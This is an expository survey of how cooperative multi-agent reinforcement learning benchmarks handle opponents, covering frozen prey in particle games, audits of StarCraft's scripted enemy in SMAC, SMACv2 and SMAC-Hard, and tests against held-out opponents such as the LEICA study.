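QMIX has the highest maximum return in Tag, with a tenth of the experience that the on-policy algorithms had. VDN has a slightly higher average return over training, so QMIX's lead comes from a high peak. The ranking also changes with separate networks (last column), where COMA more than doubles its return and MAA2C almost matches QMIX.

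In Adversary, four of the five on-policy algorithms beat all the off-policy ones. That may be because they suit the game better or because they had ten times as many steps, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Papoudakis and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings on Speaker-Listener, a particle game without an opponent, and reused them in Tag and Adversary. This counts in the benchmark's favour because nobody tuned an algorithm to beat this particular prey, although some may have ended up with settings that don't suit Tag.

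### How good is the prey?

Papoudakis and colleagues do not report how strong the frozen prey is, or how the teams would do against a different one. The library's instructions don't describe the prey's strength either, but the published numbers give some clues.

The prey trained for much less time than the predators that chase it. Its 25,000 training episodes had at most 25 steps each, or at most 625,000 steps in total. The new predators trained for 3.2 times as long with the off-policy algorithms and 32 times as long with the on-policy ones, which is equivalent to 80,000 or 800,000 full-length episodes against a frozen prey. That gave them plenty of time to discover its habits. The prey isn't necessarily weak, though, since it may have stopped improving well before its training ended.

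The returns suggest that the prey is fairly hard to catch. QMIX's best return amounts to about one touch per episode if the benchmark used the library's usual sum of rewards, which adds 30 per touch, or about three if each touch added only 10. In the test by Lowe and colleagues, MADDPG predators touched a MADDPG prey with the same 30% speed advantage as the standard game's prey 11 times per episode. The comparison is rough because their version had three obstacles instead of two, and the training may have differed in other ways.

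The prey's training opponents also matter. MADDPG came second to last in Tag, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its poor results in the benchmark partly to how it handles discrete actions. If the MADDPG predators that trained with the prey were just as poor, the prey may never have faced a well-coordinated attack.

On the other hand, this prey trained against the kind of predators that MADDPG produces, which may put MADDPG at a disadvantage. The cross-play results of Lowe and colleagues also suggest this. But such a disadvantage can explain only part of MADDPG's low score, because MADDPG also did badly in most of the benchmark's other tasks, including ones with no opponent.

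Freezing may distort Adversary more than Tag. In Tag, the prey's dodging should work reasonably well against any predators. In Adversary, the adversary has to infer the goal from the team's movements, and it learned to do this by watching one particular team. If the first agent to move in that team usually went to the goal, the adversary would learn to follow the first mover, and a new team could fool it in every episode by sending the first mover to the other landmark. A high return in Adversary could therefore come from a general skill at deception or from a single trick that works only on that frozen adversary.

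The five seeds vary the team's training but all use the same pretrained opponent, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between opponents. The ± 3.81 for QMIX measures only how much its return varies between runs against this prey.

Testing with more preys would have added little computing time. Papoudakis and colleagues found that a step of Tag with random actions takes about half a millisecond on a personal computer. At that speed, a 100-episode test takes about 1.2 seconds, and testing all 45 teams in the main comparison against four more preys takes less than four minutes. Simulating the 625,000 steps to train each additional prey takes about five minutes. The networks' calculations would add to these times, but the total would still be small compared with the roughly 139,000 hours of processor time that the whole benchmark used.

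### A prey that follows a written rule

A designer can write a rule for the prey instead of training it. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) did this in *FACMAC*, which introduces an algorithm of the same name that combines policies like MADDPG's with a team estimate like QMIX's. To test it in "a purely cooperative environment", they replaced the prey in simple tag with a hard-coded one.

At every step, their prey samples several positions and moves to the one whose closest predator is farthest away. Suppose one position is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 away from the three predators, and another is 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 away. The prey chooses the second, because its closest predator is 0.7 away instead of 0.5. The prey reacts to everything the predators do but doesn't plan ahead, so it can run into a trap that closes a few steps later.

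Peng and colleagues changed other parts of the game too. The players move on a torus, so anyone who leaves one side comes back on the other, and the predators can't drive the prey into a corner of the map. The predators see only what is nearby, and they see one another about 60% of the time. The team gets a reward of 10 when a predator touches the prey. Because of these changes, returns in their game aren't comparable with returns in EPyMARL's Tag, even though both games are based on simple tag.

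FACMAC scored higher than MADDPG over five runs of 2 million steps each, and MADDPG did poorly in larger versions with six or nine predators. Peng and colleagues observed that in these larger games the FACMAC predators chased the prey, while the MADDPG predators spent most of their time chasing each other. This observation is more useful than the returns alone because it shows that the MADDPG teams failed through bad coordination, not because the prey was too clever for them.

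In another version, with three predators, a touch earned 10 points only if a second predator was close by, and a predator that touched the prey alone cost the team 1 point. Neither standard FACMAC nor MADDPG learned anything useful here. Standard FACMAC, like QMIX, assumes that raising one agent's own estimate can't lower the team's estimate. But in this game, touching the prey is good or bad depending on where the teammates are. A variant of FACMAC without the assumption learned to catch the prey.

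Rules can also control partners. POSGGym's *Predator Prey* documentation lists ready-made policies for predators. One heads for the closest prey it can see, or else for the closest predator, and explores at random if it sees neither. Another explores in a clockwise spiral instead of at random. A new predator that trains alongside one of these policies has a frozen partner.

### A prey that moves at random

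The simplest replacement opponent is a prey that moves randomly and ignores the predators chasing it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020) used one in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they tested an algorithm called LICA on three predators. They took this prey from an earlier paper and said they did so "to focus on cooperative behavior".

The shared reward depended on the distance between the prey and the nearest predator and included a bonus for a capture, which ended the game. Each algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, with five seeds, and fewer steps to capture meant better performance. LICA learned about as fast as the other methods and reached about the same final performance.

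Zhou and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy to separate the algorithms, probably because the prey moved at random. They also point out that independent DDPG was already competitive in their particle games, although its agents learn separately, with no mechanism for teamwork. This makes sense, because a prey that doesn't react can't exploit bad coordination. Its speed hardly helps it either, since random moves largely cancel out and a single predator can walk up to it.

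The random prey was meant to direct attention to cooperation, but it removed most of the need for cooperation, because predators have less reason to surround a prey that doesn't run away from them.

### Football opponents

Football simulators often have a computer player that can serve as the frozen side. *Pre-trained Policies*, part of the documentation for the football benchmark GRF-MARL, describes the default setup for a hard five-against-five game. One side starts with a random policy and learns, while the game's built-in AI controls the other. The same settings accept other pretrained policies in place of the built-in AI, so researchers can change the opponent without rewriting the game.

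Peng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the RoboCup football simulator lacked both good computer-controlled opponents for benchmarks and a convenient interface for learning agents. They also ruled out another football game because it had no purely cooperative setting.

The Multi-Agent MuJoCo benchmark has no opponents. It divides control of a simulated robot's joints among several agents, so that, for example, two agents have to make one robot run. The agents get the same reward that a single controller of the robot would get. A task like this doesn't need to be converted from competitive to cooperative, but it also doesn't test how a team deals with an opponent.

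### Recorded games

In offline reinforcement learning, agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games and can't try anything out. If the recordings come from a predator-prey game, they show how the prey responded to the recorded predators, but not how it would respond to a new plan. To test the trained team in the actual game, researchers again need a policy for the prey, and the result may depend on whether it is the same policy the prey followed in the recordings.

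Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* that coordination remains hard even when the data are fixed. They studied conservative Q-learning, an offline method that gives deliberately low value estimates to actions outside the data. In a game where agents have to spread out over several landmarks, the method's improvement over the policy that produced the data shrank considerably as the number of agents rose from one to five. The improvement did not shrink in a version that required no cooperation. The game had no opponent and the data never changed, so the difficulty came from coordinating with teammates.

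InstaDeep's *og marl* catalogue labels a dataset from simple_adversary, the game behind the Adversary task, "Competitive", while Papoudakis and colleagues count their version of the game among the fully cooperative tasks. Both labels can be right, because the opponent may learn in one version and not in the other. Anyone comparing results from the two sources has to find out what controlled the adversary in each.

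### Why researchers freeze the opponent

Many authors, including Peng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, say only that they want a cooperative task. Similarly, according to the current instructions for EPyMARL, uoe-agents' *Extended Python MARL framework*, users can add the pretrained prey and adversary "to make these tasks fully cooperative". This doesn't explain why anyone would start from a competitive game when there are plenty of cooperative ones. Some of the other reasons are stated in the sources, and some are inferences from what researchers did.

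*EPyMARL 2.0*, a post by Agents Lab, the group that maintains the library, lists COMA, VDN and QMIX as algorithms that need a shared reward. Before this 2024 update, EPyMARL required a shared reward for every algorithm, even IQL and MAPPO, which can handle separate rewards in principle. The group doesn't mention this restriction as the reason for freezing the prey, but the restriction must have made some kind of conversion necessary.

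**Software for single agents.** Phantom, a library for multi-agent simulations, has an adapter that presents a simulation as a single-agent task. The user supplies fixed policies for all the other agents. According to the documentation, the adapter is meant to let people use learning software written for one agent.

Making scores comparable is a plausible motive for freezing the prey. Papoudakis and colleagues complain that the field lacks common tasks and criteria, though they don't give comparability as a reason for the frozen prey. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, who all worked on the EPyMARL benchmark, recommend fixed opponents for measuring progress in their textbook.

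Freezing the prey reduces non-stationarity by removing one changing player, but this may not have been the aim. Papoudakis and colleagues list non-stationarity as the main difficulty of their particle games, including the two converted ones, where the teammates still change as they learn. They think non-stationarity limits IQL in tasks that need close coordination because of its replay buffer.

Reproducibility may be one reason benchmarks replace the opponent, though this is an inference. Papoudakis and colleagues published their opponents' networks, which describe the opponents more exactly than any text could. Peng and colleagues describe their prey in one sentence that leaves out how many positions it samples, so a reader has to look in the code they released. Reproducing a published opponent also requires the same version of the game. The older EPyMARL instructions run Tag in the group's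 own copy of the particle games, while the current ones use PettingZoo, a library with its own version. If the rules differ even slightly, the same prey may be easier or harder to catch.

**Computation.** One frozen prey was enough for 90 training runs in Tag (nine algorithms, five seeds and two ways of sharing networks). A learning prey would have had to be trained again in every run, and the results would still have been hard to compare. Saving computation is not among the stated reasons for any of the benchmarks above, and the small amount of computing involved suggests that it mattered less than the other reasons, at least in simple games.

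### Keeping both sides in training

Researchers can also leave the game competitive. Bettini teaches this approach using simple tag in *Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (DDPG) with TorchRL Tutorial*, so newcomers may encounter the same game as a contest there and as a team task elsewhere.

Researchers can compare algorithms in the competitive version by training predators and prey separately and then testing them against each other, as Lowe and colleagues did with MADDPG and DDPG. The nine algorithms and five seeds of the EPyMARL benchmark would produce 45 predator teams and up to 45 prey, or up to 2,025 pairings. At 1.2 seconds per pairing, simulating all 2,025 would take about 41 minutes.

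Training is the bigger obstacle, because QMIX and VDN can't train both sides at once with opposed rewards. Someone has to decide how their preys should learn and against which predators. The results also fill a large table instead of giving one number per algorithm, and the table may not show a clear winner. A frozen prey avoids both problems, but only because the designers have already chosen a single prey, which is one column of that table.

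Some researchers take a middle way and use several frozen opponents, as Gavin and Bronz do with their drones.

### The practice in 2026

The conversion from the EPyMARL benchmark is still in use. In April 2026, the uoe-agents instructions still listed the commands for Tag and Adversary with their pretrained opponents as the way to repeat the original experiments. Walden and colleagues converted simple tag in nearly the same way that year.

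These examples don't show how common the practice is. Walden and colleagues also trained their own prey instead of using the one from EPyMARL, so a return of 31 would not mean the same thing in both versions.

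## Audits of the StarCraft benchmark and its scripted enemy

The StarCraft tasks in the EPyMARL benchmark come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), probably the most popular benchmark for cooperative teams. After SMAC had been in use for years, several groups checked what its scripted enemy does and how much a team has to observe to beat it.

### One agent per unit

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark built on the commercial war game StarCraft II. Players of the full game gather resources, build bases and command whole armies, but SMAC keeps only the battles. Each unit in the learning army is controlled by a separate agent, which sees other units up to a distance of 9 and can shoot enemies up to a distance of 6. The team earns points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and the total is scaled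 so that a perfect game earns about 20. Researchers usually report the share of games won.

Some of the 14 maps are even fights, such as 2s3z, where two stalkers (which shoot) and three zealots (which fight at close range) face an identical army. Others are lopsided. On corridor, six zealots face 24 zerglings and have to block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded.

Samvelyan and colleagues chose cooperative tasks partly to avoid the question of which opponents to test against, but SMAC still has an opponent. They described it as the game's built-in scripted AI at level 7, "very difficult", and asked other researchers not to change the level. They wrote in the appendix that, in their experiments, this setting "does significantly impact" how the enemy handles its units. The sentence also contains a "however", which makes little sense unless a "not" is missing.

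### Removing the AI player

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) wanted to rebuild SMAC without StarCraft II in *SMAClite*, so they had to know how the enemy behaves. It seemed too simple to them for a "very difficult" AI, so they switched the AI through its difficulty levels on three maps (MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor) while the learning side chose its actions at random with a fixed seed. The enemy units behaved the same way every time, and the rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. Removing the AI player altogether also changed nothing.

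They concluded that the built-in AI almost certainly never gives the enemy units an order. The units' only order comes from a script in each map file, and it is to "attack-move" towards a point, usually where the learning army starts. Units on an attack-move march to the point, attack whatever they meet on the way, and guard it once they arrive.

The exact match is strong evidence, because a single different order would have moved some unit and, in a battle with dozens of units, almost certainly changed the damage somewhere. Removing the player is better evidence than changing the level, since an AI might play small battles identically at every level. Still, Michalski and colleagues tested only three of the 14 maps, and only against random agents. They could have missed an AI that steps in when, say, its units have chased the agents around the map for a minute. They also don't report how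 many games they ran.

If they are right, SMAC's enemy is frozen but reactive, like the hard-coded prey of Peng and colleagues. It isn't a strong player, and the hard maps are difficult because of the armies. Comparisons between algorithms are still fair, but a high win rate against a "very difficult" AI is less impressive than it sounds.

### The same order in a different game

SMAClite gives its enemy units only one attack-move order. Michalski and colleagues trained a team in SMAClite on each of six maps, then tested it in the original SMAC without further training. The table shows average returns, with the team's score in SMAC at the start of its training for comparison.

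| Map | Algorithm | Trained team in SMAClite | Trained team in SMAC | Same team in SMAC at the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | QMIX | 16.22 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 20 | 8.96 | 3.09 |
| MMM2 | MAPPO | 24.63 | 6.70 | 1.87 |
| corridor | MAA2C | 20.25 | 4.48 | 3.35 |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL | 18.1 | 9.33 | 3.13 |
| bane_vs_bane | IA2C | 19.14 | 19.84 | 18.97 |

Training in SMAClite improved the score in SMAC on every map, and Michalski and colleagues take this as evidence that the two games require similar skills. But on four of the six maps the team lost about half of its return or more, even though the enemy had the same kind of order in both games.

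Part of the reason is how the units carry out the order. SMAClite has its own movement code, and StarCraft's zerglings are much better at surrounding a line of zealots, which is what the corridor team was trying to prevent. A frozen opponent therefore includes the game's rules for moving and choosing targets as well as the order. Apart from the enemy's behavior, SMAClite also leaves out attack animations, so attacks land instantly and are harder to dodge.

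SMAClite and SMAC also score MMM2 differently. The SMAClite team learned to kill the enemy's healer last, because it could damage healed enemies again for more reward, and this took its total reward past 20. In SMAC, according to Michalski and colleagues, enemy healing reduces the team's reward, so leaving the healer until last would hurt the team.

### Playing without looking

An open-loop policy chooses actions from the time step alone, while a closed-loop policy uses what it observes. If a game always starts in the same state and has no randomness, some open-loop joint policy is optimal, because the team can replay the best sequence of actions and get the same result every time.

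Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, used this fact to test SMAC. They used MAPPO and QMIX to train open-loop teams, which received only the time step and each agent's identity, and compared them with teams that also received the normal observations. The comparison is imperfect because the open-loop MAPPO teams also got SMAC's list of currently available actions. An agent can attack an enemy only within shooting range, so the list reveals something about where the enemies are. Both kinds of team could use the full game state during training, as is usual for these algorithms.

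The open-loop teams did worse overall, but no worse on some maps. Ellis and colleagues plot the win rates as curves, so the last column below is based on their description of the curves. The middle columns show win rates from 2019, when Samvelyan and colleagues tested both QMIX with normal observations and a hand-written rule that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy.

| Map | QMIX, 2019 | "Attack the nearest", 2019 | Open-loop teams in the later test |
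|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 99% | 90% | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 1c3s5z | 97% | 81% | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 3s5z | 97% | 42% | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| bane_vs_bane | 85% | 43% | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49% | 0% | High win rate, but far below teams with observations |
| MMM2 | 69% | 0% | Good with QMIX |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58% | 0% | Good with QMIX, nothing learned with MAPPO |
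| 5m_vs_6m | 70% | 0% | No good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3% | 0% | No good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2% | 0% | No good policy |
| corridor | 1% | 0% | No good policy |

The crude rule won a fair number of games on the four maps where observations made no difference, and on no others in this table. But open-loop play can also work on harder maps. On MMM2, the learning army is outnumbered and the crude rule never won, yet a QMIX team did well without normal observations. On 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO failed without them but QMIX did better, so one algorithm's failure doesn't prove that a map requires observations.

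In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tested how well a new network could predict trained QMIX teams' estimates of future reward when every feature of the game was hidden. On most maps the typical error was below 12% of the average estimate, which they took as a sign that the observations hardly matter. This seems weaker evidence than the results from the open-loop teams. Future reward falls during a battle, so elapsed time alone predicts much of it, and which unit an agent should target could still depend on what it sees.

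### Fixed starts or a fixed enemy?

Replaying a sequence of actions works only if the battle unfolds nearly the same way each time. In SMAC the armies start with the same units in the same places, and the enemy follows the same rule. Varying either the start or the enemy could break the replay. For example, if the zerglings sometimes came from the left and sometimes from the right, a team that can't see them would have to guess which.

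Ellis and colleagues' new benchmark, SMACv2, changes how battles start but not how the enemy is controlled. Before each battle it draws units at random from three types, two with a probability of 45% each and a special type with 10%. It also randomises the starting positions. In some battles the enemy army mirrors the learning army across the map, and in others the enemies stand along four diagonals around it. Sight and attack ranges now depend on unit type, as in the full game, with a minimum attack range.

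Open-loop teams failed on every SMACv2 map, so randomising the start was enough to make observations necessary, even though the built-in AI still ran the enemy. Ellis and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time in five-against-five battles. Without random starting positions, MAPPO with normal observations won close to 100% of its games, compared with about half on the evenly matched SMACv2 maps. The unit types also had a large effect, while the new ranges had only a small one.

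These experiments measure the effect of varying the start against a fixed enemy. None of them kept the start fixed and varied the enemy, so they can't show how much the fixed enemy contributes. A later benchmark, SMAC-HARD, does vary the enemy's scripts. The open-loop results therefore don't establish that SMAC's frozen enemy is the problem, and the SMACv2 results don't establish that the problem is gone.

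Ellis and colleagues noticed that the enemy in SMACv2 still pursues the learning army aggressively, so a team can lure it out of position, especially when its units fight at close range. Random starts force a team to do the luring from many different positions, but the enemy's script never adapts to this. A team could therefore get very good at SMACv2 and still depend on luring. Ellis and colleagues left training both armies for future work, and the later StarCraft II battle arena lets learning teams fight each other.

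### Do SMAC's winners win elsewhere?

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) audit the algorithms in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They object that researchers mostly test cooperative algorithms on SMAC and Google Research Football, where a team plays against bots with fixed policies. They argue that these games reward skills such as surviving attacks and stopping goals, but give little weight to joint exploration and precise timing. They call only tasks without such bots "fully cooperative", although the term usually includes SMAC.

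They ran 11 algorithms with five seeds each on tasks without opponents. In level-based foraging, agents search a grid for food and have to collect it together. In the warehouse task they deliver shelves, and in Overcooked they cook and serve soup. Three algorithms designed to improve exploration, EOI, EMC and MASER, had achieved top results on SMAC or football but did badly on most of these tasks. For example, on a 20 × 20 foraging grid with five agents, the standard algorithms MAA2C and MAPPO scored 0.78 and 0.57 out of 1, while none of the three scored above 0.03.

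MASER, however, had the best score on the smaller of two tasks in which agents unlock rooms by standing on pressure plates. CDS, another exploration method with top results on SMAC and football, scored 0 on the same foraging grid but was among the best in the warehouse. With four agents in a small warehouse, it scored 27.4, compared with 6.9 for MAA2C.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think their results support the worry that the field has overfitted to a few benchmarks. That seems plausible, but it differs from a predator team overfitting to one prey. Every team in their study learned its task from scratch, so none carried over habits from fighting StarCraft's enemy. Instead, the design of the algorithms may have overfitted, if researchers kept the ideas that raised scores on SMAC and dropped the rest.

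The results also don't show that the frozen opponent was to blame. The new tasks differ from SMAC in much more than the missing enemy. Many give a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, while SMAC usually rewards every hit. Some also give the agents images instead of lists of numbers. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failures of EMC and MASER to how these methods explore. Both use estimates of future reward to guide exploration, and these estimates are misleading when agents almost never receive a reward. But rare rewards can't fully explain the failures, because both methods had done well on versions of SMAC with rare rewards.

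The hyperparameters may also have affected the results. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the values recommended in the original papers for the newer algorithms and EPyMARL's defaults for MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX. EPyMARL's own benchmark included foraging and warehouse tasks, so its defaults may suit those tasks better, although the researchers report that tuning made no significant difference in preliminary runs. Isolating the effect of the frozen opponent would require changing only the enemy within one game, while keeping the map, observations and rewards the same.

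### What a team can ignore and what it does ignore

When an open-loop team wins on 3s5z, it proves that the map can be won with almost no observations. A normal team may still watch the enemy closely and adjust its aim, even though it could have won without doing so. Two teams with the same win rate could differ in this way, and the open-loop experiment would not show it.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studies a small game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and the team scores for correct predictions. Teams with neither observations nor memory scored 9.23 on average, close to the 9.97 of teams with both, so agents can play the game well without either. Among the teams that had observations, knowing an agent's observation helped very little in predicting its action, which means that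 these teams had mostly settled on fixed habits too. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with unfamiliar ones that had fixed policies, the scores fell to between 4 and 5.

Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so the agents could not succeed with a prearranged routine. Agents with memory learned to follow the cycles, and their actions depended much more on what they saw than the earlier agents' actions had, which shows that the networks were capable of making more use of their observations.

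The group later applied measurements of this kind to 37 tasks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). Twelve were versions of SMAC and SMACv2 maps in a separate simulator, SMAX. Networks with memory beat networks without it on all twelve. This does not necessarily contradict the open-loop results, because this test removed memory from agents that still had their observations, whereas Ellis and colleagues removed the observations and kept the timestep. Memory can also help an agent keep track of time, so it could improve performance on a map that can still be won by replaying a fixed sequence of actions.

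The measurements also cast some doubt on SMACv2's redesign. One agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions in two thirds of the SMAC maps and two thirds of the SMACv2 maps, so the new maps were no more demanding in this respect. The evidence is weak because it covers only three SMACv2 maps.

Tessera and colleagues stress that their results describe what IPPO and MAPPO teams learned, and that other algorithms might learn something else on the same maps. The measurements are also correlations from ordinary play. A StarCraft team whose actions closely follow the enemy's position may be able to respond to whatever the enemy does, or it may only be able to handle an enemy that always advances. Teams of both kinds could look the same in ordinary SMAC games, because the enemy always advances in them.

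## Tests that change the opponent after training

To test whether a StarCraft team can respond to whatever its enemy does, researchers can freeze the team's policy after training and give it an enemy that behaves differently.

### Seen and held-out opponents

Researchers usually divide the opponents into two sets. The team trains only against the first set (the seen opponents), and the researchers keep the second set (the held-out opponents) for testing. After training, the team plays both sets without learning further. The gap is the difference between its average scores against the two sets. For example, a team that wins 60% of its games against seen opponents and 35% against held-out ones has a gap of 25 percentage points.

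The meaning of the gap depends on how the researchers chose the held-out opponents. Suppose three predators have trained against ten frozen prey. An eleventh prey trained the same way with a new random seed probably dodges similarly, so a small gap would only show that the predators haven't memorised ten particular networks. A prey trained with a different algorithm, or one that follows a hand-written rule, is a harder test. Testing against a prey trained specifically to escape these predators gives a result closer to their worst-case performance than to their average.

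The held-out preys may also be less skilled than the seen ones, in which case the gap could be zero or negative even if the predators rely heavily on habits of the preys they trained with. A small gap also doesn't mean that the predators play well, since a team that loses to every prey has a gap of zero.

### New scripts for SMAC's enemy

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, argued that teams overfit to SMAC's scripted enemy. They also found that enemy units get stuck at the learning team's starting point if they reach it without detecting anyone. Some teams learned to hide at first and then kill the stuck units one at a time, especially on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

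The SMAC-HARD benchmark replaces the single opponent script with several and draws one at random for each battle. Language models helped write the scripts. One module planned a strategy, another turned it into code, and a third analyzed simulated battles and suggested improvements.

In what they call a black-box test, Deng and colleagues used QMIX, MAPPO and two related algorithms, QPLEX and HAPPO, to train teams against the original enemy for 10 million steps, then tested the teams against the new mixture. All four algorithms had a win rate of zero on 12 of the 23 maps. QMIX averaged about 12% over all maps.

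The main exceptions were maps where three stalkers, which shoot, fight zealots, which have to come close.

| Win rate against the new scripts | 3 zealots | 4 zealots | 5 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 34% | 75% | 53% |
| QPLEX | 36% | 51% | 86% |
| MAPPO | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| HAPPO | 37% | 0% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues suggest that a crude attack is enough to beat three zealots, while four or five force the team to learn kiting, which means shooting, stepping back and shooting again. Kiting should work against almost any zealot, so teams that learn it should cope better with new scripts. The results for QPLEX and MAPPO fit this explanation well, but HAPPO's don't. HAPPO may never have learned to kite properly, since after 2 million steps against the original enemy it won only 21% of its battles with five zealots, compared with MAPPO's 97%.

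### 189 versions of one enemy

Kim and colleagues found a similar collapse in the SMAX simulator, where researchers can easily replace the enemy's policy. MAPPO and QMIX teams won nearly all their battles against SMAX's default enemy but did badly when the enemy followed a different strategy.

Training against several enemies is an obvious remedy, and most of their study tests how well it works. They built a family of scripted enemies from five settings:

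- whether the enemy shoots at all;
- whether it attacks the closest unit, the weakest or a random one;
- whether it is "persistent", which presumably means that it sticks with a target;
- whether it moves towards the centre of the map, towards the learning team or at random;
- a separate targeting rule, again closest, weakest or random.

Enemies that shoot can combine these settings in 54 ways. Enemies that don't shoot have only nine combinations, because the attack rule and persistence have no effect on them. That makes 63 strategies, and enemies can start at any of three distances from the team, which gives 189 configurations.

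Kim and colleagues trained teams on a small set of 3 configurations, a medium set of 10 and a large set of 30, and held out 3, 5 and 10 others, respectively, for testing. They ran eight seeds for each set on each of five maps, with 10 million steps per run. The table gives average win rates in percent, with seen configurations first and held-out ones second.

| Algorithm | Small set | Medium set | Large set | Overall |
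|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 | 61.0 / 34.5 |
| MAPPO with context inference | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 | 64.4 / 40.1 |
| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 | 58.1 / 33.9 |
| LAIES | 44.7 / 40.9 | 59.8 / 9.8 | 57.2 / 14.0 | 53.9 / 21.5 |
| SHAQ | 2.5 / 1.8 | 22.0 / 15.0 | 33.3 / 24.6 | 19.3 / 13.8 |
| M3DDPG | 7.0 / 6.7 | 15.6 / 0.3 | 15.1 / 1.0 | 12.6 / 2.7 |
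| M3PPO | 42.1 / 34.5 | 31.7 / 1.8 | 46.5 / 9.5 | 40.1 / 15.3 |
| LEICA | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 | 78.2 / 59.5 |

LEICA is Kim and colleagues' own method. In the second row, each MAPPO agent also has a network that infers the type of enemy from the agent's history. LAIES gives agents an extra reward for influencing the state of the game, and SHAQ is another value-decomposition method.

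MAPPO's overall win rate is 26.5 points lower against held-out enemies than against seen ones, and the drop is much larger for the medium and large sets than for the small one. Scores against seen enemies are also a poor guide to scores against held-out ones. On the medium set, LAIES outscores every method except LEICA against seen enemies, but it wins only half as often as MAPPO against held-out ones. SHAQ's overall gap is just 5.5 points, compared with LEICA's 18.7, but only because SHAQ loses most of its battles against both seen and held-out enemies.

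M3DDPG and M3PPO use minimax training, which prepares a team for harmful changes in other agents' behaviour. M3PPO is Kim and colleagues' adaptation of this idea to MAPPO, and it does about 20 points worse than MAPPO against both sets. In both methods the adversary perturbs actions, while the held-out enemies follow different scripts, so the result is weak evidence about minimax methods that search over complete enemy policies.

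### How LEICA works

In an exogenous Dec-POMDP, a team can't control its enemy's next move, but it can influence later moves by changing the situation the enemy responds to. LEICA adds a reward for actions that do this.

1. It sorts the numbers that describe the state into those that the team's actions change directly, such as its own units' positions, and those that the enemy mostly controls. To do this it trains a network to predict the next state, swaps one agent's action for another, and checks which predictions change. It fixes the split after the first 10% of training.
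2. Each agent learns two summaries of its own history. One helps to predict the directly controlled numbers and the other helps to predict the enemy's response.
3. It gives each directly controlled number a weight. Early in training, the weight mostly reflects how strongly that number affects the predicted enemy response. Later it mostly reflects how much it affects the team's expected return.
4. It predicts how much an agent's action changes these numbers and subtracts the average change over the actions the agent might have taken. The weighted result, multiplied by 0.03, is added to the agent's reward.

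If zealots usually follow a stalker that steps back, the stalker's position has a large weight early on, and moves that change that position more than usual earn a small bonus. In battles of three stalkers against six zealots, the weights started out concentrated on the stalkers' positions and later shifted to the enemies' health. All the extra prediction happens during training, and the finished agents act on their own histories.

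The added reward seems to matter more than the summaries. When Kim and colleagues removed the reward but kept the summaries, LEICA's held-out win rate on the medium set fell from about 55% to 28.1%. Plain MAPPO's was 19.7%.

LEICA beats MAPPO by 25 points against held-out enemies and by 17 against seen ones. Much of its advantage may therefore come from better play in general, with only about 8 points coming from a smaller gap between seen and held-out enemies. The advantage also varies between maps. Against the large set's held-out enemies, LEICA scores 10.4 points higher than QMIX, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.6 to 24.7 after accounting for the choice of maps.

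Kim and colleagues designed both the method and the test, although they tuned the competing algorithms with the same procedure. They also tried LEICA in simple tag, where predators and prey learned together. Replacing MAPPO predators with LEICA predators raised the predators' return slightly, from 162.7 to 168.6 against a MAPPO prey and from 159.2 to 165.2 against a LEICA prey. They call the evidence preliminary.

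### Why more training enemies didn't close the gap

MAPPO's win rate against held-out enemies was 66.5% when the team had trained against three enemies, but only 17.2% when it had trained against 30. This doesn't show that variety is harmful, because several other things changed along with the number of enemies.

The training budget stayed at 10 million steps, or about 3.3 million per configuration in the small set, 1 million in the medium set and 333,000 in the large one. MAPPO's win rate against seen enemies also fell, from 75.7% to 53.5%, so these teams hadn't mastered even the enemies they trained with. Longer training might help, but every run was the same length, so the results don't show whether it would.

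The held-out enemies also differed between the two experiments. In the small experiment, all six configurations start at the same distance, and two of the three held-out ones differ from a training configuration in only one setting. In the medium experiment, every held-out configuration differs from the nearest training configuration in two settings. A small gap between training and held-out results is therefore much easier to achieve in the small experiment.

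The medium and large sets are easier to compare, because the large training set contains all ten medium configurations and the large held-out set contains all five medium ones. From medium to large, MAPPO's held-out win rate barely changes (19.7% to 17.2%), QMIX's rises from 16.8% to 23.4%, and LEICA's falls from 55.1% to 33.9%. So the effect of adding enemies depends on the algorithm, at least with this budget. The comparison is still imperfect, because the large test adds five new enemies and the published averages don't separate them from the old ones.

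The held-out enemies may also be harder to beat than the seen ones. In the large training set, 5 of the 30 enemies never shoot, while all 10 held-out enemies do. If MAPPO won every battle against those five, its win rate against the other 25 would be about 44%, and the gap between seen and held-out enemies would shrink from 36 points to 27. Persistent enemies make up 13 of the 30 training configurations but 9 of the 10 held-out ones, which could also contribute to the gap.

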